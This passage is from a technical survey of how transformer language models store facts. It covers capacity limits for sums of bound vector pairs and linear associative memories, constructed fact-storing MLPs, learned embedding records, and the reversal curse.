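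Retrieval by pointer can also look like retrieval by key. Zeng and colleagues used two prompts with the same list in the same order, so the model would have given the same answer whether the vector they copied stood for "mango" or for "the fourth entry". Distinguishing the two requires prompts in which the key and its position point to different items.

| No. | Prediction if the network binds roles to fillers | Rival account | What the rival predicts |
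|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vector of an unseen role–filler pair follows from the vectors of its parts. | One atomic vector per combination | An unseen pair has no vector, and the known vectors give no way to calculate one. |
| 2 | Subtracting one bound pair and adding another changes only that pair. | Lookup by nonlinear units | The effect depends on what else is present, and the edit may do nothing or disturb other answers. |
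| 3 | Errors are confusions among stored items and grow with load. | Pointers followed by attention | Errors come from similar pointers, such as neighbouring positions. Extra items do little harm while pointers stay distinct. |
| 4 | Elementary vectors are nearly orthogonal. | Lookup by nonlinear units | Related items share directions, and the units filter out harmful overlap. |
| 5 | Each relation has one reusable, roughly invertible operator. | Lookup by nonlinear units | Different facts use different units, so no single operator covers the relation or reverses it. |
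| 6 | A key retrieves the item bound to it. | Pointers followed by attention | The answer comes from wherever the pointer leads, even if a different key is stored there. |

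## How many facts a sum of bound pairs can hold

Each pair added to a sum increases the crosstalk, so retrieval must start to fail at some point. For random vectors, a short calculation gives the approximate number of pairs at which this happens. The calculation applies to a single activation vector and, with small changes, to a weight matrix.

### The limit for one vector

Take a vector of D components that holds k pairs, and a clean-up vocabulary of M vectors. After unbinding, the right filler scores about 1, and each unrelated vector scores 0 with a standard deviation of √(k/D). Clean-up fails if even one wrong vector beats the right one, so what counts is the highest wrong score. The highest of M independent draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 ln M) standard deviations above the mean. Retrieval therefore needs

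√(2 ln M) · √(k/D) < 1, or k < D / (2 ln M)

For D = 4,096, the width of many models with about 7 billion parameters, and a vocabulary of M = 2,996 items, the limit is about 256 pairs. Enlarging the vocabulary lowers the limit slowly because the limit depends on the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 50,000 items, it is still 189. Plate reached a similar conclusion for circular convolution. Schlegel and colleagues report that the vocabulary can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions without any loss of accuracy.

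The limit is optimistic, because the right filler's score also varies. At 256 pairs its standard deviation is 0.25, so it often falls below the highest wrong score. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) gives a better formula, which comes from *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018):

accuracy = ∫ h(x) · Φ(x/σ)^(M−1) dx

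Here h is the probability density of the right filler's score, σ is the standard deviation of the wrong scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For each possible right score x, the second factor is the probability that all M − 1 wrong scores fall below it. The formula closely matched simulations of three VSAs with 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 64. For D = 4,096 and M = 2,996, it gives an accuracy of about 67% at 256 pairs and 99% at about 110 pairs. Even 110 pairs is far more than Kanerva's practical estimate of ten or fewer.

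These are estimates, but Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2026), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, proved bounds for several schemes, including one that rounds every component of the sum to +1 or −1. In that scheme, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(M/δ) is enough to test, with an error probability of at most δ, whether a record contains a given key–value pair. This bound has the same form as the estimate but doesn't specify the constant, so it can't confirm the figure of 256.

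By the same rough reasoning as before, rounding the sum once, at the end, lowers the limit by a factor of 2/π, from 256 pairs to about 163. Rounding after every addition is much worse. Clarkson and colleagues show that after r vectors have been added this way, the first vector matches the result in a fraction 1/2 + 1/2^r of its components. With ten vectors that is 50.1%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The residual stream avoids this problem because it adds its updates without rounding.

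### From one vector to a weight matrix

Now let a weight matrix hold p facts, each with a key and a value:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₚkₚᵀ

It is a TPR, like the matrix in linear attention. Used in this way, W is a *linear associative memory*. If the keys have length 1, reading it with key kⱼ gives

W kⱼ = vⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·kⱼ), summing over all i other than j

The first term is the answer and the second is crosstalk. To pick an answer, the model takes the inner product of this result with every candidate value. For a wrong candidate v, the crosstalk contributes the sum of (v·vᵢ)(kᵢ·kⱼ). If the vectors are random and have d components, each of the two inner products is typically about 1/√d in size, so their product is about 1/d. A sum of p such terms has a standard deviation of about √p/d. The right answer scores about 1 and has to beat p − 1 others, so the condition is

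√(2 ln p) · √p/d < 1, or p ln p < d²/2

This is the limit for a single vector with D = d² and M = p, as expected, since a matrix is a vector of d² numbers arranged in a square.

Only d keys can be exactly orthogonal, so requiring orthogonality limits the sum to d facts. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that if the keys can overlap somewhat, the plain sum of outer products can store a number of facts proportional to d², up to logarithmic factors.

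Two groups then worked out the exact limit for large d. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, applied methods from statistical physics to a simplified problem in which every key has its own set of competing answers. They obtained p log p / d² = 1/2, matching the rough calculation. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, had independently conjectured the same value, and in August 2026 they proved it for the original problem. A matrix that retrieves every fact almost certainly exists below this threshold and almost certainly does not exist above it.

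The plain sum does not reach this limit, because its right scores vary as well and must exceed the wrong ones for all p facts at once. That makes about p² comparisons between a right score and a wrong one. Each difference has a standard deviation of √(2p)/d, so the largest fluctuation is about √(2 ln p²) · √(2p)/d, which equals √(8p ln p)/d. Keeping it below 1 requires p ln p < d²/8, and Barnfield and colleagues prove that the plain sum works up to that point. To go further, they use the plain sum on most of the coordinates and reserve a small block to correct the facts that came out wrong or nearly wrong. Giorlandino and colleagues find that the best matrix raises every right score just above the level that the wrong ones reach, whereas the plain sum leaves some right scores higher than necessary and others too low.

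For d = 4,096, the matrix has 16.8 million weights. The best such matrix can hold about 628,000 facts, or one for every 27 weights, and the plain sum can hold about 174,000. These figures come from formulas that are exact only for infinitely large d, and matrices of practical size do somewhat better. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction of 3p log log p to the required d², which would raise the larger figure to about 860,000. Every attention head's matrix has low rank, but this reduces capacity less than proportionally. The threshold is 0.50 at full rank, at least 0.46 at half rank and at least 0.31 at a quarter.

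### What the limit assumes

The threshold applies to keys and values drawn independently from a normal distribution. It still applies if the vectors are stretched in some directions, because W can undo any invertible linear transformation. This argument doesn't cover clusters of similar vectors, which are common in trained models. The threshold is also based only on the numbers in W, but a model can store information in learned embeddings too.

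Another assumption is that every key has a different answer, but many countries use the euro and millions of people share a birthplace. When keys share an answer, their crosstalk adds up along a single value vector instead of spreading over many, and Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity of a linear memory may then fall as low as d.

Finally, the requirement that the right answer rank first for every fact may be too strict for a layer in the middle of a network, since later layers can refine its output. Barnfield and colleagues also analyse a weaker requirement, that the right answer rank near the top. For d = 4,096, their formula implies that a matrix could rank the right answer in the top 1% of candidates for nearly all of about 2 million facts.

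### Facts with two keys

So far each fact has had a single key, but "The currency of Mexico is the peso" has two, a subject and a relation. In Nichani and colleagues' model of factual recall, attention retrieves the vectors for both words from the text and adds them, so the MLP receives the bundle mexico + currency rather than a bound pair.

Scoring the subject and relation separately is sometimes enough to find the right answer. In a version of the model with attention alone, an answer gets one point if it fits the subject and one if it fits the relation. For Mexico's currency, the peso scores 2, while the yen and Mexico City each score 1. This works only if different relations have different sets of answers, which Nichani and colleagues assume.

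Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, drop that assumption. In their example, Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, while Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston. Given jack + born, the scheme above awards two points to each city. No other choice of linear weights would help. Let F and G be the amounts by which a person and a relation favour Boston over New York. The four facts require

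F(Jack) + G(born) > 0 and F(Alice) + G(worked) > 0

F(Jack) + G(worked) < 0 and F(Alice) + G(born) < 0

Each line adds up to the same total, F(Jack) + F(Alice) + G(born) + G(worked), which would have to be both positive and negative. The binding problem therefore also occurs in the weights.

A nonlinear neuron solves it. Suppose that there is one neuron per fact, that all the embeddings are orthogonal and have length 1, and that each neuron squares its match with the input. For jack + born, the result is:

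| Neuron's input vector | Its output | Match | Match squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| jack + born | Boston | 2 | 4 |
| jack + worked | New York | 1 | 1 |
| alice + born | New York | 1 | 1 |
| alice + worked | Boston | 0 | 0 |

The cities tie at 2 points each without squaring, but squaring makes Boston win 4 to 2. If a is the match with the subject and b is the match with the relation, then (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, and 2ab is positive only when both match.

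Huang and colleagues build their MLP out of neurons like these. They add one set that recovers the relation from the subject and answer, and another that recovers the subject from the relation and answer. The network needs three neurons for every possible combination of subject and answer, so with 1,000 of each it needs 3 million neurons.

Nichani and colleagues' MLP is far more economical because it spreads each fact over all the neurons. The neurons have random input vectors, and their output vectors are chosen so that the layer computes approximately

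Σᵢ vᵢ (xᵢ·x)^q

where xᵢ is the input for fact i, scaled to length 1, and q is a whole number. The currency of Mexico has a similarity of about 1/2 with the capital of Mexico, because they share a subject, and also with the currency of Japan. Raising 1/2 to the fifth power reduces it to 1/32, while a perfect match stays at 1. With m neurons, such a layer can hold a number of facts proportional to md, up to logarithmic factors.

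Nichani and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on random facts and searched for the largest set that each could learn with at least 99% accuracy. The number of facts grew in proportion to the total number of parameters, and a model could make up for a smaller MLP with more attention parameters, or the reverse, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the relevant words. Partway through training, the models went through a stage of using only the relation, so a model asked for the capital of France would name a random capital. Nichani and colleagues prove that this stage occurs in a simplified model when there are many more subjects than relations.

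The proportional growth is limited evidence for the theory, because it shows that the memory is efficient but not that it is a sum of bound pairs. Any memory needs about p log M bits to pick one of M answers for each of p keys. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of facts therefore can't grow faster than the number of parameters, whatever the memory's design.

### Does the hidden layer bind?

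Whether such an MLP binds the subject to the relation depends on how strict one is. Its input is only a bundle, but the activity of its hidden neurons depends on the combination. For neurons that square their match, there is even an exact link to the tensor product:

(w·x)² = (w ⊗ w) · (x ⊗ x)

If x = s + r, then x ⊗ x is the sum of Smolensky's bound pair, s ⊗ r, and three other products. The neuron responds to the bound pair although no layer explicitly computes it.

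VSA researchers have long used a similar method, called *context-dependent thinning*, for vectors with a few 1s and many 0s. It superimposes the input vectors, shuffles a copy of the result, and keeps only the 1s whose positions also hold a 1 in the shuffled copy. Which 1s remain depends on all the inputs together. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* says this can count as binding, or as a combination of bundling and binding. On that broad view, the MLP also performs binding.

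The strict definition also requires unbinding. Huang and colleagues' network can find the subject from the relation and the answer, but only because it has extra neurons for doing so. It has no neuron for a fact it was not built to store, whereas binding in a VSA works for any pair without training. One neuron per fact is therefore better described as lookup by nonlinear units, one of the alternatives to binding. Nichani and colleagues' random neurons are a closer match, since even a new pair produces a distinctive pattern across them, although the layer has no answer attached to that pattern.

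The capacity of language models is some evidence against the idea that they use one neuron per fact. Such a neuron needs d input weights and d output weights, or 8,192 weights for d = 4,096. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLPs are Hebbians* that this is much less efficient than the near-optimal rate at which language models have been found to store facts. So most facts are probably spread over many neurons, each of which helps to store many facts.

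### Building an MLP from a list of facts

If facts are spread out like this, it should be possible to calculate an MLP's weights from a list of facts, without training. Two closely related groups have done this more efficiently than Nichani and colleagues.

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) build an MLP from two parts. An encoder turns each key into a short code for its answer, and a linear decoder expands the code into a full vector whose inner product is highest with the right answer. The codes can be short because a random projection to a number of dimensions proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary roughly preserves the relevant inner products. The length needed depends on the answers' *decodability*, ρ, which measures how well the best possible outputs separate each answer from its closest competitor. In experiments,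 ρ predicted the required MLP size with an R² above 0.97, for both constructed MLPs and those trained by gradient descent.

An answer's own vector is not always the best output for that answer. If two answer vectors point in the same direction but one is twice as long, outputting the shorter one gives the longer one a higher score. VSAs avoid this problem by giving all their vectors the same length.

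The design by Garcia and colleagues is closer to VSA theory. Each hidden neuron multiplies two matches between the input and random vectors. The output weights are then a plain sum of outer products, with the hidden pattern for each fact as its key and the answer as its value. For random embeddings, the right answer beats every other by at least

1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons and C a constant. The crosstalk has the same form as in a linear memory, with md in place of d².

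| Construction | Parameters for F facts, up to a constant factor | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | F log F | any |
| Nichani and colleagues | F log¹² F | random |
| Dugan and colleagues | F log F / ρ² | nearly any, if ρ > 0 |
| Garcia and colleagues | F log F | random; others need more, depending on how they cluster |

In practice, Dugan and colleagues' construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than Nichani and colleagues' to store the same number of facts, but about 20 times as many as a trained MLP. Garcia and colleagues reduced that last gap to 6 to 10 times by also fitting the hidden weights to the data. The constructions' parameter counts therefore grow at the right rate with the number of facts, but training still finds considerably smaller solutions.

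Garcia and colleagues also prove that *every* MLP is a sum of this kind. Write the MLP as B h(z), where h(z) is the hidden pattern for input z. Take any inputs x₁ to x_F, and let A be the average of h(xᵢ)h(xᵢ)ᵀ. If A has an inverse, then

B h(z) = B A A⁻¹ h(z) = (1/F) Σᵢ MLP(xᵢ) · [h(xᵢ)ᵀ A⁻¹ h(z)]

The right side is a sum of stored outputs, each weighted by how well its key matches z. The equation holds whatever the MLP has learned and for almost any choice of inputs, provided there are enough of them, so we can't learn from it how a particular model stores its facts. The description of softmax attention as an infinitely large TPR has the same limitation.

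### Swapping one MLP for another

If an MLP acts as a table of facts, replacing it with another table should change the model's answers and little else. Both groups tested this in one-layer transformers. They first built or trained an MLP to hold a set of facts, froze it, and trained the rest of the transformer around it.

To use the MLP inside a transformer, Dugan and colleagues had to remove the residual connections, give the MLP the same embeddings as the transformer, freeze the normalisation step before the MLP, and fix the value and output matrices of attention to the identity. The key that attention passes to the MLP also always contains some noise. Garcia and colleagues found that an MLP could store every fact and still be of little use to the transformer until it scored the right answers above the others by a clear margin.

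The main test used sentences about books and their authors. When Dugan and colleagues swapped in an MLP with entirely new facts, the transformer gave the new answers with over 99% accuracy, without further training. Its loss on words unrelated to the facts rose by only about 3%. Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts and compared swapping the MLP with methods that adjust the existing weights. The score combined success on the changed facts, accuracy on the unchanged ones and success on paraphrases. Swapping scored 0.999, and the best of the other methods, AlphaEdit, scored 0.550. In a similar comparison, an MLP with calculated rather than trained weights scored above 0.98, and the best alternative scored 0.847.

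The comparison gives swapping an advantage, because the new MLP was built from a complete list of the facts, including those meant to stay the same. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, whose facts are spread over many layers that also do other work. The test also provides little evidence about binding, because all the facts concerned a single relation, so the book alone could serve as the key. A version with overlapping answers, like Jack's and Alice's cities, would show whether a replaceable MLP can also handle facts that depend on the combination of subject and relation.

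## Small transformers trained on invented facts

In most of the capacity results above, the vectors for subjects and answers are fixed labels, and the weight matrices store the facts. But a transformer also learns those vectors, so it could store facts in them. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that small transformers do this, and that a subject's vector then closely resembles a VSA record.

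### Facts in the embedding table

Their task has N subjects and R relations. Each relation pairs every subject with a different answer at random (a random *bijection*), so there is no pattern to exploit and the model has to memorise the pairings. All the relations use the same N answers, so Boston can be both Jack's birthplace and Alice's workplace, whereas Nichani and colleagues had assumed separate answers for each relation.

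Ravfogel and colleagues first build a solution by hand. Every answer y gets a code v(y), a list of 6 log₂ N components that are all +1 or −1. A subject's embedding lists the codes of its answers, one block per relation, and ends with a 0. A relation's embedding is all zeros except for the relation's number at the end. If "born" is relation 1 and "worked" is relation 2, then

jack = (v(Boston), v(New York), 0)

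worked = (0, 0, 2)

Attention adds the two, which gives (v(Boston), v(New York), 2). The MLP now has to keep block 2 and delete block 1. For a question about relation j, it computes f = 2|ℓ − j| for each block ℓ, so f is 0 for the right block and at least 2 for every other block. It then replaces each component c of the block with

ReLU(c − f) − ReLU(−c − f)

When f is 0, this leaves c unchanged. When f is 2 or more, both terms are 0, because c is always +1 or −1. The blocks add up to v(New York).

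This construction needs d = 6R log₂ N + 1 dimensions, and the number of neurons also grows only with R log N. The MLP contains no facts. The total parameter count is similar to other constructions, because the embedding table needs a long embedding for each of the N subjects. But the model looks up only one row of that table, whereas it multiplies by every weight in an MLP.

In VSA terms, the subject's embedding is a record, with relations as roles and answers as fillers. If M₁ is the matrix that puts a code into block 1, and so on, then

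jack = M₁ v(Boston) + M₂ v(New York)

which is matrix binding. The difference from a standard VSA is in the unbinding. A VSA would multiply the record by M₂ᵀ, but a transformer's weights are the same for every question, so it can't pick a matrix to suit the relation. The MLP instead uses the relation's number to switch off the other blocks, which requires a nonlinear function. As a result, the other facts about Jack add no crosstalk.

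### What training finds

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and 2 to 16 relations to see whether training arrives at a similar solution. Models with at least 128 dimensions memorised every fact, regardless of the number of relations. In a control experiment, they froze the input embeddings at their random starting values, so the other weights had to store the facts. These models needed at least 512 dimensions for 16 relations.

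They also fixed the number of relations at 8, varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, and searched for the smallest d that gave 95% accuracy. With learned embeddings, this minimum d grew linearly with log N. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to N when the MLP had a fixed 64 neurons, and to √N when the MLP widened along with d. Both rates make sense if the facts are in the MLP, because its number of weights is proportional to d when its width is fixed and to d² when it widens with d.

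Three further tests looked at how the learned embeddings work:

- **Readouts.** For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map from subject embeddings to answer vectors. When the model had enough dimensions, the map was almost always right about subjects left out of the fit. With frozen embeddings, it did no better than chance.
- **Swaps.** They used these maps to find the smallest change to a vector that would replace one answer, such as Jack's birthplace, with another. The model then gave the new birthplace and mostly kept its other answers about Jack.
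- **New facts.** They froze the trained MLP, drew entirely new random facts, and calculated a new embedding for each subject from the readout maps. The model reached substantial accuracy on the new facts without any retraining, which would be impossible if the MLP had stored the old ones.

The readouts are evidence for binding because the map worked on subjects left out of its fit. Each relation is a bijection, so the data used for the fit never paired these subjects' answers with that relation. If the network had an unrelated atomic vector for each pair of relation and answer, the map would have failed on them. The swaps support prediction 2, that replacing one bound pair changes only that pair. The test with new facts provides less evidence about prediction 1, which concerns unseen pairs. Every answer occurs once with every relation, so the training data already contained all the pairs,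 and only their combinations into records were new.

### Codes that are not random

The number of dimensions a record of random codes needs also grows with log N, so this growth does not by itself show that the model keeps its facts in separate blocks. Such a record can hold about D/(2 ln M) pairs, as calculated earlier, so R facts per subject and N possible answers would need about 2R ln N dimensions. For 16 relations and 4,096 answers, that is 266 dimensions, or about 600 for 99% accuracy. The trained models got everything right with 128 dimensions and reached 99% with 64, so learned codes with a nonlinear selector do better than random codes with linear unbinding.

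This is evidence against prediction 4, that elementary vectors are nearly orthogonal. With 128 dimensions and 16 relations, each relation gets only 8 dimensions on average, far too few for 4,096 nearly orthogonal codes. Even in the hand-built solution, two answer codes can have a similarity of 0.75, because the selector completely removes the other blocks and the codes only need to be distinguishable. The subject vectors aren't arbitrary labels either, since their contents depend on the facts. Like the Othello results, this is evidence against random codes but not against binding.

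An earlier study, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), also found that embeddings take on the structure of the facts. The researchers trained transformers to memorise the links of a large graph in which many separate paths lead out from one root. The models also learned to give the whole path to a given endpoint, including endpoints whose full paths were not in the training data. If the links were stored as a sum of outer products of random vectors, finding a path would require a chain of lookups, and the difficulty of learning that chain should grow exponentially with path length. The learned embeddings instead reflected the distance between nodes, including nodes that never appeared together in training. The researchers argue that a shortage of capacity can't explain this structure, because it emerges even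 where a plain lookup table would be just as compact.

Prediction 3 is that errors are confusions among stored items and grow with load. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by giving models too few dimensions for 16 relations. At 24, 32 and 48 dimensions, between 78% and 84% of errors gave the right subject's answer to a different relation, such as Jack's workplace instead of his birthplace. Random wrong answers would do so 0.37% of the time. At 48 dimensions, accuracy was 59%, and the model put an average of 36% of its probability on the right answer and 34% on the same subject's other answers. At 24 dimensions, accuracy was 6%.

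So the errors are what one would expect from an overloaded record, but a lookup table in the weights would also produce some of them, because two questions about Jack share half their input. Models with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy also confused relations this way, in 39% of their errors compared with 84%. The share of such errors is therefore more informative than their presence.

### Questions with several steps

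A record contains the answers about its subject, but not the answers about those answers. "Who is the mother of the wife of Jack?" requires the wife's record, and Jack's embedding has only a code for her name. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a transformer that must answer immediately can handle questions with k steps in two ways:

| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
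| Look up each step in the MLP | k | proportional to k + log N + log R | proportional to N·R |
| Store every possible path in the embedding | k | proportional to Rᵏ log N + k | proportional to Rᵏ log N |
| Write out the intermediate answers | 1 | proportional to R log N + k | proportional to R log N |

The last row avoids the problem by having the model write out intermediate answers. Once it has written the wife's name, it can look up her embedding, which holds her own record, much as a VSA cleans up an intermediate result before the next step. With 16 relations and four steps, each subject has 65,536 possible paths, so the saving is large. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower bound by counting the sets of facts a model would have to distinguish. It shows that without intermediate answers, a model with small embeddings must have many parameters elsewhere.

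In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, models that wrote out the steps were almost perfect even with 16 relations and four steps. Their training data included all the intermediate answers. Models that answered immediately got much worse as steps and relations increased. Models with frozen embeddings failed in nearly all cases, even when they wrote out the steps.

### Signs of records in pretrained models

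Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for similar records in five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They used 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with 42 relations. For each relation, they fitted a linear probe that maps the model's vector at the end of the subject's name to the unembedding vector for the first token of the answer. They scored each probe by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

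At the best layer, the average score ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. On facts from T-REx, a dataset that aligns Wikipedia text with a knowledge base, the probes ranked the right answer first in 53–55% of cases, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy varied a lot between relations, with about 85% for languages spoken but only 30–40% for place of birth.

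Some of this may be informed guessing, since a probe can often infer a person's language or country from the style of their name. The score for people was already 0.44 at the embedding layer, before the model had done any processing. Ravfogel and colleagues did not try swaps in these models, so it's unclear whether the models use the information the probes find.

The best layers were usually well past the middle of the network, whereas the small models had the records in their embeddings from the start. Most real names consist of several tokens, though, so no single embedding can hold the record of a person called Mary Smith. To check the effect of natural language, Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer model on sentences about the same entities. It memorised over 99% of the facts. Linear readouts gave the right answer 71% of the time from the embeddings, but only 52% after the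 layer. In a similar experiment where each entity had a single token, readout accuracy was over 97%.

### The reversal curse

In this kind of record, Jack's vector includes a code for Boston, but nothing in Boston's vector leads back to Jack. Language models have a similar weakness, which *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described and named. A model that learns "A is B" in training often can't answer questions that start from B.

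"The Reversal Curse" fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Accuracy was 96.7% when a question gave the description and asked for the name, as in the training data, but 0.1% when it gave the name and asked for the description. Including other facts in both orders in the training data didn't help. GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The problem affects stored facts rather than relations given in context, since models can easily reverse a statement in the prompt.

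Many VSAs would not have this problem, because their unbinding works in both directions. Even a linear associative memory contains the reverse fact. If W = v kᵀ and both vectors have length 1, then W k = v and Wᵀ v = k. But a transformer multiplies by W and has no step that multiplies by Wᵀ.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, prove that the reversal curse occurs in a simple model that scores token y after token x by xᵀΘy. If every token has its own coordinate, training on the i-th token followed by the j-th raises the matrix entry Θᵢⱼ but not Θⱼᵢ, which the reverse question depends on. With random embeddings in enough dimensions, the model still fails on the reverse of a pair it learned in only one direction, even after learning every other pair in both.

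The reversal curse is therefore compatible with storing facts as bound pairs, but it is a problem for prediction 5. If each relation had one reusable, roughly invertible operator, a model that learned a fact in one direction should be able to recall it in the other.

### Models that escape the curse

In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found models that do seem to have such operators. They invented 1,000 families of ten people each, connected by eight relations such as husband, mother and son. For half the families, the training data contained all 36 facts. For the other half, it left out who was whose father or mother, and the models were tested on these facts. The models could work them out from facts about husbands, wives, sons and daughters.

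They trained 27 transformers with 206 million parameters each, varying the random seed and the *weight decay*, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. Every model learned the training facts perfectly. With weight decay below 1, all of them did badly on the missing facts. With higher values, some models still failed, but others were almost perfect. These values are high compared with the 0.1 that Ravfogel and colleagues used.

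Kim and colleagues then compared a model that scored below 40% with one that scored above 98%. They tested three ways in which a relation r might connect the vectors of a subject s and an object o:

- **Linear:** an affine map takes s to the vector from which the model predicts o.
- **Translational:** o is approximately s plus a fixed vector for the relation.
- **Bilinear:** the score sᵀMᵣo is close to 1 for true pairs and 0 for false ones, where Mᵣ is a matrix for the relation.

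The probes were fitted on 125 families and tested on 125 others. Guessing among the plausible members of the right family would be right one third of the time. In the successful model, the bilinear probe exceeded 95% accuracy in the middle layers, while the other two stayed near or below one third. In the unsuccessful model, all three probes did badly.

The comparison somewhat favored the bilinear probe. Each of its matrices had about 800,000 adjustable parameters, whereas the linear probe was computed from the model's derivatives on ten examples. Using 500 examples didn't help the linear probe, though. The same bilinear probe also failed on the unsuccessful model despite its flexibility, so the two models do differ, although the ranking of the probes is less certain.

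A bilinear score fits VSA theory well because

sᵀMᵣo = (Mᵣᵀs) · o

The right side applies the relation's matrix to the subject (unbinding) and compares the result with each candidate (clean-up). Kim and colleagues also tested whether the matrices follow the expected algebra. The transpose of the matrix for "husband" worked for "wife", and the product of the matrices for "husband" and "mother" worked for "father".

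The first result is almost automatic. Since sᵀMo equals oᵀMᵀs, any matrix that gives high scores only to true couples will do so in either direction. The second result is stronger evidence, because a matrix can score individual relations well without combining correctly with other matrices.

However, a bilinear probe's success does not show that the model *applies* an operator. Ravfogel and colleagues' readouts have the same form, since they multiply a subject's vector by a matrix for the relation and compare the result with the answer vectors. A bilinear probe would also succeed if each person's vector were a record that included their spouse and parents. Researchers would then be using the operator to read the record, and the model would still need some other process to work out the missing parents and add them to the record.

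The editing experiment gives some evidence that the structure matters. Kim and colleagues made 50 separate edits in each model, each changing one woman's husband by fine-tuning the output weights of one MLP layer on the new fact. The edit nearly always worked in both kinds of model. In models without the curse, the change also carried over to related facts, so the new husband had the right wife and the children had a new father. In models with the curse, this almost never happened, and the edits did more damage to unrelated facts.

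Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear probe predicted how well edits carried over, with an R² of 0.939. But the models largely split into two groups, one that solved the task and one that didn't, and almost any measure that separates the groups would produce a high R². Nobody removed the bilinear structure from a successful model to see whether reversal or editing then failed. Edits worked best in layers 1 to 4, whereas the probe did best in layers 6 to 9. Kim and colleagues suggest that edits work best where the representation is still forming.

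### Is it a binding problem?

The family task is unusually easy in one respect, because a family name leaves only a few candidates. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, made models choose from tens of thousands of entities. Some facts appeared in both directions, so the model could learn the rule, and others in only one. When each entity had its own single embedding, ordinary transformers learned to reverse the facts, with mean reciprocal ranks between 0.81 and 0.98. Accuracy was 0% when each entity instead had a two-token name and ten entities shared each token.

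Wang and Sun propose two explanations, the first of which is *inconsistency*. A model uses its lower layers to build a representation of a subject from its name, but its upper layers to represent an entity it is about to name, and nothing forces these representations to match when the entity is the same. Wang and Sun use "binding" to mean connecting the two representations, rather than attaching a filler to a role. A VSA avoids the problem because it represents Mary with the same vector whether she is the subject or the answer.

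The second explanation, *entanglement*, is a form of crosstalk during learning. Suppose that entities a and b activate the hidden neurons of an MLP in patterns α and β. A training step with learning rate η on its output weights then changes the vector for a by

Δa = −η (α·α) ∂L/∂a − η (α·β) ∂L/∂b

where L is the training loss. The second term is an unwanted change caused by learning about b. It is larger when the patterns overlap more, and similar names tend to make them overlap.

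Wang and Sun tested the first explanation by training models to predict the vector of the answer instead of its name. This made reversal possible, but performance fell as models got deeper or as more entities shared each name token. To reduce the entanglement, they added a memory layer that in effect gives each name its own embedding, which improved results considerably. The memory layer didn't help an ordinary transformer, so consistent entity representations seem to be needed first. Both changes rely on knowing in advance where the model represents each entity, which is much harder with ordinary text.

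These results suggest that an operator can be invertible in practice only if its output is the kind of vector it can take as input, which adds a condition to prediction 5. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) encouraged this by adding trivial statements such as "The name of Bob is Bob" to the training data. They prove that this is enough to break the reversal curse in a one-layer transformer, provided that the vector for "wife" is the negative of the vector for "husband".

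A simplified case with one couple shows why. Let the columns of a matrix stand for the inputs Alice and Bob, and the rows for the same two people as outputs. The fact that Alice's husband is Bob fills the lower left entry, and the trivial statements fill the diagonal. That leaves a choice for the upper right entry, which leads from Bob back to Alice:

| Upper right entry | Matrix, row by row | Sum of singular values |
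|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 2.24 |
| 1 | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 |

Gradient descent on a product of two matrices favours solutions with a small sum of singular values, so it tends to fill in the reverse fact. Weight decay also favours such solutions, which may be why it mattered in the family experiments. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a reworded version of the method raised accuracy on reversed questions from about zero to 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% with one-token names and 10% with three-token names. This agrees with Wang and Sun's finding that names are a large part of the problem.

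But a model can also pass reversal tests without an invertible operator. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models trained to fill in masked words could often answer reversed questions, with accuracies between 17% and 100% depending on the model and dataset. Accuracy fell to 0% when the training never masked the name that a reversed question asks for, so the models needed training on predicting A from B.

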